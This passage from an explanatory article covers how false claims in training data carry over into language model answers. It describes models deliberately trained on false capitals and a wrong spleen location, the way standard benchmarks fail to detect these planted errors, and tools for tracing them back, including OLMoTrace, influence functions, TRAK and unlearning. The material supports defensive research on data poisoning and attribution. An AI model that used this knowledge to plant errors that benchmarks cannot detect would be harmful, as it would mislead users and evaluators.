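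Test results also depend on how the question is worded and how the answers are marked. A version of Llama trained on 12 false capitals gave one false answer if the marker accepted only a bare city name, six if full sentences also counted, and 11 when the prompt asked for a sentence. In the bushfire study described earlier, only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the posts' figure of 183, so searching the answers for that number would have missed the other eight.

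General benchmarks are too broad to test for copied errors. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model to place the spleen on the right side of the body, and it favoured the false location in all 12 targeted tests. On MMLU, a standard test with 14,042 questions, it scored only 0.2 points below a model trained on the correct location. Six of those questions mention the spleen, but only two concern its location, and the model answered both correctly.

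### Tracing an answer to training text

Once a test finds a wrong answer, the next step is to find the documents behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of an open model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. The tool finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur in the data, keeps the rarest, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily a cause of the answer or evidence for it.

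OLMoTrace has found at least one copied error. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, the tool's developer, Ai2, traced a model's false statement about its knowledge cutoff to late-stage training material and used the finding to improve a larger model. The tool was less useful to the programmer Simon Willison, who reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025) that Olmo 3 wrongly described him as a co-founder of Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. The documents OLMoTrace found had nothing to do with him and matched only stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

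Influence functions don't need matching words. They estimate how a model's loss on an answer, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, would change if a document had been left out of training:

influence(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

∇L(d) describes how training on document d would change the model's parameters, and ∇L(q) does the same for the answer q. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss responds to each change. Computing H exactly is impractical for a large model, so every method approximates it.

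In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates by retraining small models without the sentences that linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then looked at facts that the original model had learned and the retrained one had not. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained both names. Many others contained only one, such as a sentence about Paris that never mentions France. Such sentences may well have helped the model learn the fact, but a curator looking for a false claim to correct would not find it in them.

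Copied errors are especially hard to trace to the training documents that contain them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. When only one document stated a fact, an attribution method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them.

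Part of the problem is that the standard calculation multiplies a word's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the model has learned the claim so well that p is 0.99, the contribution shrinks a hundredfold. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. The share of correct documents found then rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Plain keyword search also did well in their test, but the invented facts had distinctive names that made them easy to find.

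Removing the suspected documents and asking again gives stronger evidence that they caused the error. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a version of this test that avoids full retraining. Two researchers used influence functions to find the literary documents that most affected a model's social reasoning, then made the model "unlearn" them. Its score fell more than it did after unlearning random documents from the same category. The researchers could do this only because Ai2, unlike most companies, publishes its training data.

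Removing the sentences that state an error may not remove the error from a model. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the test facts that its training text supported. When they retrained it without the sentences that contained both names in a fact, only 261 of those facts disappeared.
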